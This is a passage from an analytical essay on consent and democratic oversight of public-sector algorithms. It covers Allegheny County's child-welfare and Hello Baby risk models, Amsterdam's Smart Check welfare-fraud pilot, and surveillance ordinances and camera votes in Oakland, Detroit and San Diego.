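Officials' written records are a poor guide to what happened at the meetings. Officials may have left out parents' objections, no parents may have come, or those who came may have been more worried about privacy. Minutes of the six meetings could help settle this, and MuckRock, a website for public-records requests, lists a request for them. Documents also can't show whether an objection changed an official's mind.

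Pandey and Saxena say they included one document written by the community in each case, to compare with the official record, but all eight of their Allegheny documents came from the county or people it had hired. For the objection about poverty, they rely on separate research by Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues.

That research, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), was based on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system that would use them. Brown and colleagues thought more transparency and better communication could make people more comfortable. But a clear explanation of a score is unlikely to reassure a mother who expects the agency to treat her unfairly whatever the score is.

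Two of Brown's co-authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped design Allegheny's tool. So at least two of its designers knew about families' objections by 2019, even if the official documents do not mention those objections. By then the tool had been in use for more than two years.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool puts poor parents under closer scrutiny because it relies on records from public services that richer families rarely use. Allegheny County DHS replied that it had invited Eubanks into the agency and that her account contained "numerous inaccuracies".

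### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the tool's recommendations with what staff did. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in investigation rates. Workers reduced it to 9 per cent by considering each family's wider situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. The 20 per cent figure is hypothetical, since the county has never let the algorithm decide alone.

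The latest evaluation is more favourable to the tool. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. The error rates suggest that both groups were better off as a result. Two of the tool's designers worked on the study, although the county did not commission it.

These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the score with the score alone, whereas Rittenhouse compared decisions made with and without the score. Staff and tool together may well be fairer than either alone, which is a good reason to keep using the tool and to protect the screeners' power to overrule it. But a parent cannot know whether the screener considered her family's situation or simply followed the score.

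### Hello Baby and its opt-out

In September 2020 the county's Hello Baby programme began using a second model to score newborn babies, including many whom nobody has reported. The model predicts which babies a court will remove from home before the age of three. Dare and Gambrill had thought the county would lack grounds to override consent for this kind of scoring. But the county uses the scores only to offer help, such as nappies, childcare or visits from a social worker, and parents can opt out.

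*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on past births. Courts had removed about 20 per cent of the children with the top 5 per cent of scores, and these children accounted for 54 per cent of all removals. So about four in five families in the highest tier would not have lost their child. For them, the mistake means little more than an unnecessary offer of help, whereas a mistake by the hotline tool can lead to an investigation. The model also leaves out health records, because the county has them only for people who use publicly funded care, and this partly addresses Eubanks's complaint.

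*Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains how parents should learn about the scoring. They get information and a postcard at the hospital, and another at home a few weeks later. They then have two weeks to opt out by card, website or telephone before the county calculates a score. Opting out this way is much easier than getting an opt-out bracelet for an emergency trial. Parents also lose little by opting out, because they can still ask for help later, and Allegheny County DHS (2020) promises that their choice will not affect any child welfare case.

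It is unclear how many parents opt out. Deborah Daro, a University of Chicago researcher who reviewed the programme's ethics for the county, urged it to track the number, but the county's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) does not include it. The update does report 30,682 births between September 2020 and June 2023, with 6,218 families, or 20.3 per cent, in the top two tiers, which are meant to contain the top fifth of scores. If a tenth of parents had opted out, the share would probably have been nearer 18 per cent, so few seem to have done so. This inference is rough, because the cut-offs may have drifted or the total may include families whom hospitals referred.

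The county also reports that no family has objected to the contact, but only 38 per cent of the families it flagged enrolled. Parents who ignored the postcard may have been happy for the county to score them but not wanted the services. Still, the low enrolment shows that the county can infer little about what parents want from the fact that they didn't object.

### Does silence count as consent?

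Amy Malen, who oversees the programme, explained in Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County* that it uses an opt-out because few people opt in to anything. They "aren't reading the thing that says you have to check this box", she said. That is probably true, but people who don't read an opt-in notice are unlikely to read an opt-out notice either. If the county puts parents' silence under an opt-in down to inattention, it cannot reasonably treat their silence under an opt-out as agreement.

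Silence can sometimes express consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who moves a board meeting to another day and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they know what he is asking and what their silence will mean. They also have time to object and can do so easily, without serious loss.

Hello Baby gives parents enough time and an easy way to refuse, but many may not know they have that choice. Daro (2019), in *Hello Baby Ethical Review*, estimated that as many as 20 per cent of new parents might leave hospital without speaking to an outreach worker, and warned that others might not remember the conversation. Parents with a three-week-old baby could also easily overlook a postcard. Some may first learn about the model when a worker calls and they ask how they got on the list. Allegheny County DHS (2020) prepared an answer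 for staff to give, which explains that the model shows how likely a family is to have "future involvement with the County's child welfare system".

Wiseman (2024) reports in *Targeting Support to Families at Greatest Risk* that the county now uses hospital records of prenatal visits to identify some families before the birth. A postcard that arrives after the birth could be too late for them.

Daro calls the arrangement "passive consent" and considers it appropriate only if the risk is minimal and written approval is impractical. Written approval seems practical here, since mothers sign other forms in hospital. The FDA's reasoning on emergency research implies that people who can give or refuse consent should have the chance to do so.

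The risk is smaller than with the hotline tool, but it may not be minimal. Daro writes that the scoring adds no risk or surveillance, but also warns in the same review that workers may be quicker to report a family if they know the county has flagged it. Veale (2019), the other ethics reviewer, also notes in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* that closer contact gives the county more chances to monitor a family. The county acknowledges that accepting help could "possibly" lead to a report, because its workers must report any maltreatment they see.

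To limit these risks, the county gives service providers only names and contact details, and has pledged to use the model only for voluntary support. These are valuable protections, but a later director could abandon the pledge. Richard Wexler, who runs NCCPR, doubts that the county would keep it after the death of a child whose family had a high score.

A better method would be to ask every parent a yes-or-no question before they leave hospital and score only the families who say yes. This would avoid Malen's problem, because parents could not miss the question by failing to tick a box, and the county would learn how many object. Some parents would refuse help that their baby badly needed, but the county would have to accept that if the programme is to be voluntary.

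## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: an explainable system and a refusal that did not bind

Allegheny County discussed its tool mostly with professionals, whereas Amsterdam took its plan for a scoring model to an advisory body that included people living on welfare. That body told the city to stop, but the city tried the model on real applications anyway.

The model, called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that might need investigating for fraud or error. MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined it together, and much of what follows comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Work on Smart Check began in 2019, the year the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused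 nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer welfare applicants and to be right about more of them. More than half of its investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed in the meantime. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

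### A model that people could read

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's savings, say, had raised or lowered her score. The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity.

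The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could learn to flag that group too often, and a readable design could not fix this problem.

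### Choosing what counts as fair

Testing for bias required a definition of fairness, and different definitions gave conflicting results. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model. The percentages are high because roughly half the cases in these data warranted investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
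| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't treat them equally on all four measures at once.

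The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This was reasonable, given what an investigation can do to an innocent person, but it was a value judgment. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected Green councillor, later said that questions such as "what is bias?" belong to politics or ethics and cannot be put "into a checkbox".

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The team also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

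To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not warranted investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

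The team did not try to correct any other bias. Lighthouse Reports found that the retrained model had become less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

### Experts approve, and the public gets a register entry

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte were among the reviewers who approved the project. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city and former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, did not approve it. He warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, and that a fix for migrant women could hide unfairness to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. He also thought it was wrong in principle to judge people's future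 behaviour from data about the past.

The city described Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch agencies list the algorithms they use or are developing. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, is good by the standards of public notice. It describes the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used, the impact assessments and the steps between a flag and a final decision, which involved at least three employees. Readers can learn much more from it than a passer-by in London would from a police sign. But the entry gives no error rate. In it, the city also claims that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

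The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it abandoned the model. It marked Smart Check "out of use" but left those claims in place, and it did not include the pilot's results or mention that welfare clients had objected. Someone who relied on the register could not tell why Amsterdam gave up a system that the entry made look successful.

### The Participation Council asks the city to stop

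Dutch law requires cities to let people on welfare advise on the policies that affect them. In Amsterdam they did so through the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of groups that campaigned for them. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and explained the data, the bias analysis and the effect on applications. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, recalled that members wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them.

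Two more meetings did not persuade them. In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections:

- The model could discriminate, for example by treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud.
- It used too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities.
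- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The second objection relied on about 3 per cent of applications being fraudulent. This fits the city's own numbers. If caseworkers flagged 7 per cent of people and more than half of investigations found nothing, investigators found a problem with at most about 3.5 per cent. Some of those were probably honest mistakes, since Dutch welfare law treats any failure to supply required information as fraud.

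A low rate of fraud is a good reason not to run everyone's data through a model. The city's answer was that caseworkers already screened every application, so the 97 per cent were under suspicion with or without Smart Check, and a more accurate screen would bother fewer of them. Whether the model was disproportionate therefore depended on whether it was more accurate than the existing screening, which nobody knew in March 2022.

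In response to the Participation Council, the team cut the number of characteristics and removed age. But members had asked the city to stop the project, and the city treated their reasons as suggestions for improvement. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that recipients were able to "participate meaningfully" and played a crucial role. To its credit, it also states plainly that they wanted the project to end, whereas Pandey and Saxena found no such record of families' basic objections in Allegheny's documents. Amsterdam's case shows that a refusal can be officially recorded without stopping a project.

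The complaint about democratic control proved justified. Officials did not tell the elected city council about the pilot until March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's letter and the month the pilot was due to start. IJmker felt the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The pilot

In the 2023 pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. (The register lists April as the start of the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports places it between June and August.)

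The model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the bias found in the first tests.

The model flagged too many people, probably because it had learned from files in which more than half the cases warranted investigation. The share is far smaller among ordinary applicants, so flagging anyone who scored above 0.56 was likely too low a cut-off for them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

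Chance may be part of the answer. If equal numbers of men and women had applied, the model would have had to wrongly flag roughly 300 of the 1,600 applicants, almost one in five, before a gap of 22 per cent could be clearly distinguished from luck. With fewer mistakes, the same gap could arise without any underlying bias. A longer pilot might have settled the question.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. That left no comparison group, so the city could only compare the results with older figures.

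Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot. The council, whose elected members had no say in starting Smart Check, endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

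### Back to the caseworkers

Discrimination continued after the city stopped the model, because the work returned to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the decision "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, given that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

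Dare and Gambrill made this argument for Allegheny's tool, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that rejecting a biased model is enough. But it gave Amsterdam little reason to keep its own model. The pilot had shown no clear gain in accuracy, and the model's errors now fell more heavily on the same groups that caseworkers had been treating unfairly. Van der Vliet had never defended the caseworkers, and advocates like her had always said that the existing process was discriminatory too.

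People on welfare would have struggled to prove that women were investigated more often, because each applicant sees only her own investigation. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink counted 301 complaints over three years about how welfare staff had treated people. Since 2020, only four had been logged with the word "discrimination" in the description. The pattern was revealed only when a model was tested for bias. This was a real benefit of the project, but the city could have had it without deploying anything.

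Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias altogether, because everyone has it. A second employee checks each decision, and he planned a pilot that would add randomly chosen checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks would show how often staff find problems among people nobody suspected. The 3,400 files could not show this because they covered only people already under investigation. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

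### Could 15 people refuse for 35,000?

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would have backed Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group," he said, and members feared another scandal. He may be right that no design would have satisfied them. But when the FDA wrote its rule on emergency trials, it rejected expected refusal as a reason to skip consent. If the city knew that welfare clients would object whatever it did, it could have used the meetings to improve the model but not to obtain permission for it.

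The Participation Council may not have been able to give or withhold permission at all. The municipal ordinance that set it up, *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), gave it the right to advise and required the city's executive to weigh that advice expressly. At least a third of the seats were for welfare clients in their own right, and the rest were for client organisations, including trade unions. The executive appointed the members, normally from the Participation Council's own nominees. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and none had voted for the members, so the body lacked the kind of authority that the Havasupai council had over tribal members' affairs. Smart Check also screened new applicants, many of whom had never been clients and had no connection with the Participation Council.

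Caseworkers were already investigating innocent people, and Smart Check would have spared some of them if it had worked as intended. A veto would have let 15 people they had not chosen decide for them whether to use it. The argument that a body needs less authority to refuse than to agree, because a refusal leaves everyone where they were, would be persuasive if the existing system had been harmless.

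So the city was probably entitled to treat the letter as advice, but it was much less entitled to continue for another year without asking elected members, who could have made a decision that bound everyone. When the only official body that speaks for welfare clients calls a project a threat to their fundamental rights, politicians should have to decide publicly whether it continues, even if the objection alone is not enough to end it.

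The Participation Council was also in a poor position to insist. On 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the pilot ended, the executive proposed abolishing it, and the city council agreed in January. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, and nothing connects the decision to Smart Check. A successor followed a year later under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). It too can only advise, and former members of the old body may not join, so that other people get a turn. The executive appoints its members, so the clients' representatives still depend on the deployer for their seats.

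Van der Vliet was not surprised when the pilot failed, since a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" her group had opposed it. But the Participation Council was only an adviser, and predicting the failure correctly did not give it authority after the fact, just as PAMPer's success did not give its researchers the consent they had lacked. A patient's right to refuse an operation likewise does not depend on whether it would have cured her. The pilot also confirmed the prediction only partly, because it left the question of bias open, and no pilot could have tested the objections about privacy and democratic control.

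Deloitte and the city's own privacy experts had approved Smart Check, but people who knew the welfare office as clients had seen the danger. This is evidence that they know something the experts don't, and it should affect how much weight the city gives such advice next time.

### What explaining the model achieved

Amsterdam dealt with most of the causes of opacity that Burrell describes. It chose a model that people could read and had staff explain it to laypeople. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so reporters sent tests for officials to run on the real data and got back the totals. This method required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results, but the tests let outsiders discover the problem with parents.

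Openness about the model did not make welfare clients more willing to accept it. If anything, it made their refusal better informed, because they could object to the use of birth years only after learning that the model used them.

Being able to explain a model's scores also doesn't mean being able to predict its behavior. Smart Check's designers could account for every point in an applicant's score, but they did not foresee that the bias would change direction when the model was used on new applicants. The system was still opaque to those applicants in the way that matters most to consent, because nobody could reliably tell them how it would treat people like them.

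Even perfect predictions would not have settled the main dispute. De Zwart and the Participation Council objected to profiling people on welfare at all, and explaining more clearly how the city did it would not have answered that objection. Amnesty International takes the same view, and in June 2026 it called for a ban on governments' risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026). De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. If that model made a mistake, someone would get an unnecessary letter, much as a mistake by Hello Baby usually leads to an unneeded offer of help.

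Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, has since ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." But during the pilot, the city ran every new application through the model. Applicants could avoid being scored only by not applying for welfare, even if they understood all 15 characteristics and exactly how the model combined them.

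## Council votes on police surveillance: Oakland, Detroit and San Diego

Amsterdam's elected council learned about the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to start. Some American cities, by contrast, have laws that bar the police from buying a surveillance tool until the council has voted on it in public. Many of these laws follow a model that the ACLU promotes, called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Pandey and Saxena report that 25 places had some version of it by 2021. Because a council vote is a form of democratic authorisation, it can bind residents who disagree, unlike a consultation.

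### From impact report to council vote

Oakland, California, has one of the strictest of these laws. Its Privacy Advisory Commission (PAC), a board of nine volunteers, spent 18 months developing the text, and the council approved it unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018). The steps below come from Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021):

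1. City staff tell the commission's chair before they seek money or bids for a new tool.
2. Staff write an impact report. It must cover how the tool works, what it costs, which alternatives they considered, whether it could be "biased via algorithm" and any known failures elsewhere.
3. Staff also write a legally enforceable use policy, which covers who may see the data, how long the city keeps them and who else may receive them.
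4. The commission reviews both documents in public and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one.
5. The council votes at a public meeting announced in advance.
6. Each year staff report on how they used the tool, what data they shared, what people complained about and whether the tool worked. The council then upholds its approval or sets it aside. If it sets it aside, the city must stop using the tool.

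The council may approve a tool only after considering the commission's recommendation. It must then find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective.

Pandey and Saxena contrast this wording with Allegheny County's statement that it "sought input from the community". Allegheny County chose to engage the community and then reported doing so, whereas Oakland's council cannot lawfully act until the commission has had a chance to review the tool. The council does not need the commission's agreement, however, and may approve a tool that the commission has recommended rejecting.

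Oakland's law also lets anyone sue over a violation, and a person whose data the city misuses can recover at least $1,000. The law bars the city from signing secrecy agreements with suppliers, which deals with the simplest source of opacity Burrell identifies. Oakland also bans facial recognition and software that predicts crime, so the Met's cameras would be illegal there.

### The records Oakland's commission could not get

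The commission's hardest dispute was over automated licence-plate readers. These cameras photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate to text and check it against a list of vehicles linked to crimes. Police can also search the stored scans to see where a car has been. In 2021 Oakland's police had 35 readers mounted on patrol vehicles, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021).

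Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission, had been asking the police since 2019 for records of how they used the readers. The police told him to file a public records request, like any other resident. He did, but never received everything he asked for. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. Instead of suspending them, a council committee ordered the police to produce the records.

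Some of them arrived that August and showed that the FBI had access to scans beyond the limits in the department's policy. The police also acknowledged keeping scans for two years, although the policy said six months, and completing no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018.

Hofer sued the city in September 2021, as an individual and as director of Secure Justice, a civil rights group. The city settled in 2024, but he sued again in November 2025. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports his allegations that the police had broken the agreed rules "from the first day" and that logs recorded "millions of searches by external agencies". California law forbids sharing plate data with agencies outside the state. In 2021, the police had admitted breaches similar to those he alleged.

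The police lost very little by delaying. Under the ordinance, the city may keep using equipment it already had until the council votes on a policy for it, so a department that was slow with its paperwork kept its license plate readers. A rule that automatically suspended a tool when a report was late would have given the department a reason to file on time.

The commissioners were also badly equipped for a long dispute. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) describes them as "subject-matter experts", and most worked in privacy or technology, one of them at Facebook. But they were unpaid and had no lawyer or investigator, while Seattle had 18 privacy staff, three of whom worked full-time on its surveillance law. When Oakland's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, suggested a small group to work with the police, no commissioner volunteered.

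DeVries blamed "missteps and misunderstandings" and did not think the police were deliberately obstructing anyone. He may have been right, but the commissioners could not check. One of them, Reem Suleiman, asked "what good is this body at all" if its information was inaccurate or incomplete. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general. The problem may persist. When the commission took up the police's latest report on plate readers in June 2026, five members were voting, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2026).

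### Oakland approves more cameras

In 2025 the police asked for a two-year contract for 290 plate readers from Flock Safety, the company at the centre of most recent disputes over these cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against it. A council committee then split 2–2, which many people expected to delay the plan, but another committee sent it to the full council. On 16 December the council heard from 145 members of the public and approved the contract 7–1, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area newsroom.

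A police lieutenant told the council that license plate data had led to 98 arrests since July 2024, between five and six a month, and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns. He also credited the plate readers with deterring homicides and carjackings. In earlier reports, the police said they had used the readers to find missing people and arrest two homicide suspects.

Many residents wanted the cameras. Tuan Ngo, an immigrant from Vietnam, said they protected immigrant businesses in a city with 509 police officers, although a study had recommended 877. He added that nobody had been deported from Oakland because of Flock cameras. Other speakers feared that federal agents would use the data to deport people.

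The supporters have a serious case, since a shopkeeper who has been robbed belongs to the affected community as much as a driver whose plate is scanned. But the police figures don't establish that the cameras reduced crime, because homicides were falling across much of the United States at the time, and detectives might have made some of the arrests by other means. The ordinance also requires the council to find that no less intrusive alternative would be as effective, and a count of arrests provides almost no evidence on whether that is true.

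The council added restrictions on sharing data outside California and required five independent audits over the two years. The audits partly make up for what the commission lacked, because someone other than a volunteer will now check the police's records. Councillors also had the commission's objections when they voted. A resident who opposed the cameras has not consented to them, but has a much weaker complaint than someone whose council never considered them.

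### Detroit: the software first, the ordinance later

Detroit bought its facial recognition software in 2017, four years before it had an ordinance. The software compares a still image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, with stored photographs of faces. Pandey and Saxena write that the city signed the contract without public input or council approval, but they seem to be mistaken about the council. WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software* reports that the council approved a $1 million purchase that year, and WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract* dates the approval to July. When the council voted, no law required the police to give it an impact report or a use policy to vote on.

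Detroit's facial recognition contract expired in July 2020, but the police kept using the software, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension*. Ikonomova (2020) reported in *Detroit facial recognition here to stay* that the software had by then led to the wrongful arrests of at least two Black men. About 30 people spoke against it at a public hearing, but on 29 September the council approved a two-year extension by 6 votes to 3. WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition* gives the price as $220,000.

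Councillor James Tate, a former police department employee, said crime victims had told him they wanted "any and all tools", Metro Times reported. Raquel Castañeda-López voted no and called the technology "fundamentally flawed and racially biased".

Vice's *Detroit Extends Contract of Facial Recognition Program That Doesn’t Work* gives the police's own figures of 106 uses, 64 matches and 12 arrests, so about one use in nine contributed to an arrest. It reports that the police had used the software almost exclusively on Black people. It also cites a misidentification rate of nearly 100 per cent, but that figure comes from the police chief's estimate of what would happen if detectives relied on the software alone, which they were not supposed to do.

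In 2021 Detroit's city council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance (CIOGS) ordinance, which requires the council's approval before the city acquires new surveillance technology. Detroit's law is stricter than Oakland's on one point. According to the City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025), the council must find that a tool will not have "a disparate impact on any community or group".

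But Detroit's police can bypass public input in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. The city's ordinance did not define the term and allowed the police to deal with such cases behind closed doors, BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology but is it enough* reports. Tawana Petty, an early supporter of the ordinance, called the exception "a predictable slippery slope". Police chief James Craig defended his department's use of technology as constitutional, in WXYZ's *Facial recognition controversy Detroit City Council approves ordinance to increase transparency*. Oakland limits its similar exception to cases where the police believe in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury, or that evidence of one is about to be destroyed. They must stop using the tool when the emergency ends and then report to the commission. Oakland also makes an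 exception for very large public events.

Petty's pessimism looks justified so far. Two years later, BridgeDetroit reported that surveillance tools had multiplied and that the law had "largely failed to create oversight". Advocates blamed loopholes and missing data from city departments.

### Can a majority accept a burden for other people?

Elected councils routinely impose unequal burdens. A bus depot makes one street noisier to serve the whole city, and hardly anyone thinks its residents should have a veto. A citywide benefit is a weaker justification for surveillance when the burden depends on race or immigration status, or when the people who bear it cannot vote.

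A finding that benefits outweigh costs does not protect such people, because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose plate readers reduce car thefts, a benefit worth $20 a year to each of 95,000 residents. The other 5,000 residents are immigrants who now avoid driving to work or to a clinic, at a cost of $300 each. The benefits total $1.9 million and the costs $1.5 million, so the cameras pass, although each of the 5,000 loses fifteen times what any neighbour gains. Oakland's separate finding on civil rights matters because, if councillors take it seriously, no amount of benefit to other people can make up for failing it.

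Some of those 5,000 may not be citizens and so cannot vote. They can speak at a public meeting, but someone who fears deportation may not want to give her name at city hall. Her protection then depends on whether representatives she cannot vote for care what happens to her.

Nearly four in five Detroit residents are Black, and so were most of the councillors, so the 2020 vote does not fit the usual picture of a majority imposing on a minority. Petty described it as the day "a predominantly Black city council squashed a Black city". But many of the crime victims Tate had in mind were presumably Black as well. Black Detroiters disagreed about whether crime or the software was the greater danger, and an elected council is a reasonable place to settle such a disagreement.

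The people most at risk were a much smaller group, those whose photographs were in the database and who looked like a suspect. Majority support for the software cannot make it acceptable to jail an innocent man on a poor match. Detroit's main protection against this came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, one of the men wrongly arrested. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone.

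A council can authorise an unequal burden, but it should know who will bear it, and some harms should be prohibited however the council votes. Detroit's rule against disparate impact comes closest to requiring this. A year before the rule existed, the council renewed the contract for software that police used almost exclusively on Black people. Read literally, the rule would have been very hard to reconcile with that use, even in a mostly Black city.

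### San Diego turns its cameras off twice

About ten years ago San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to collect traffic and parking data. The city's sustainability department had proposed them. It took the police more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune report republished by PANA, an immigrant and refugee group that campaigned against the cameras. Residents could hardly have objected to police surveillance when the city approved the lights, because even the police didn't know it was possible.

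In 2018 detectives began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. It also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man in the back. But people wanted to know who had access to the cameras and whether the police were watching them, and a coalition of civil rights groups and technology experts formed to oppose the system. The city shut it down in late summer 2020.

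San Diego then adopted its own surveillance ordinance and set up a privacy advisory board. In 2023 the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock's license plate readers. The board advised against them, but the council approved them. The council has since voted several times to continue using them, most recently in June 2026.

San Diego reversed itself within five months. In October, councillor Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the licence plate readers, withdrew his support because immigrant families feared that federal agents were using the data. PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026) reports that a council committee then voted unanimously to stop using them. On 12 November, news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a civilian during an internal investigation.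 Raul Campillo, another supporter on the council, called for the programme's immediate suspension.

On 16 November 2026 the San Diego City Council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the city's use of automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs) and streetlight cameras (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*). Mayor Todd Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", but before the vote he promised not to veto the decision because the technology had "clearly lost public trust".

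Under the ordinance, a yearly review lets councillors change or cancel their approval of any surveillance tool, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), which republishes a report by the broadcaster KPBS. The council president moved the review forward from December because of the news. An annual review gives a city something like a patient's right to leave a drug trial at any time, although the city has to leave as a whole. The review also made withdrawal an ordinary item of business, so nobody had to prove that the original approval had been a mistake.

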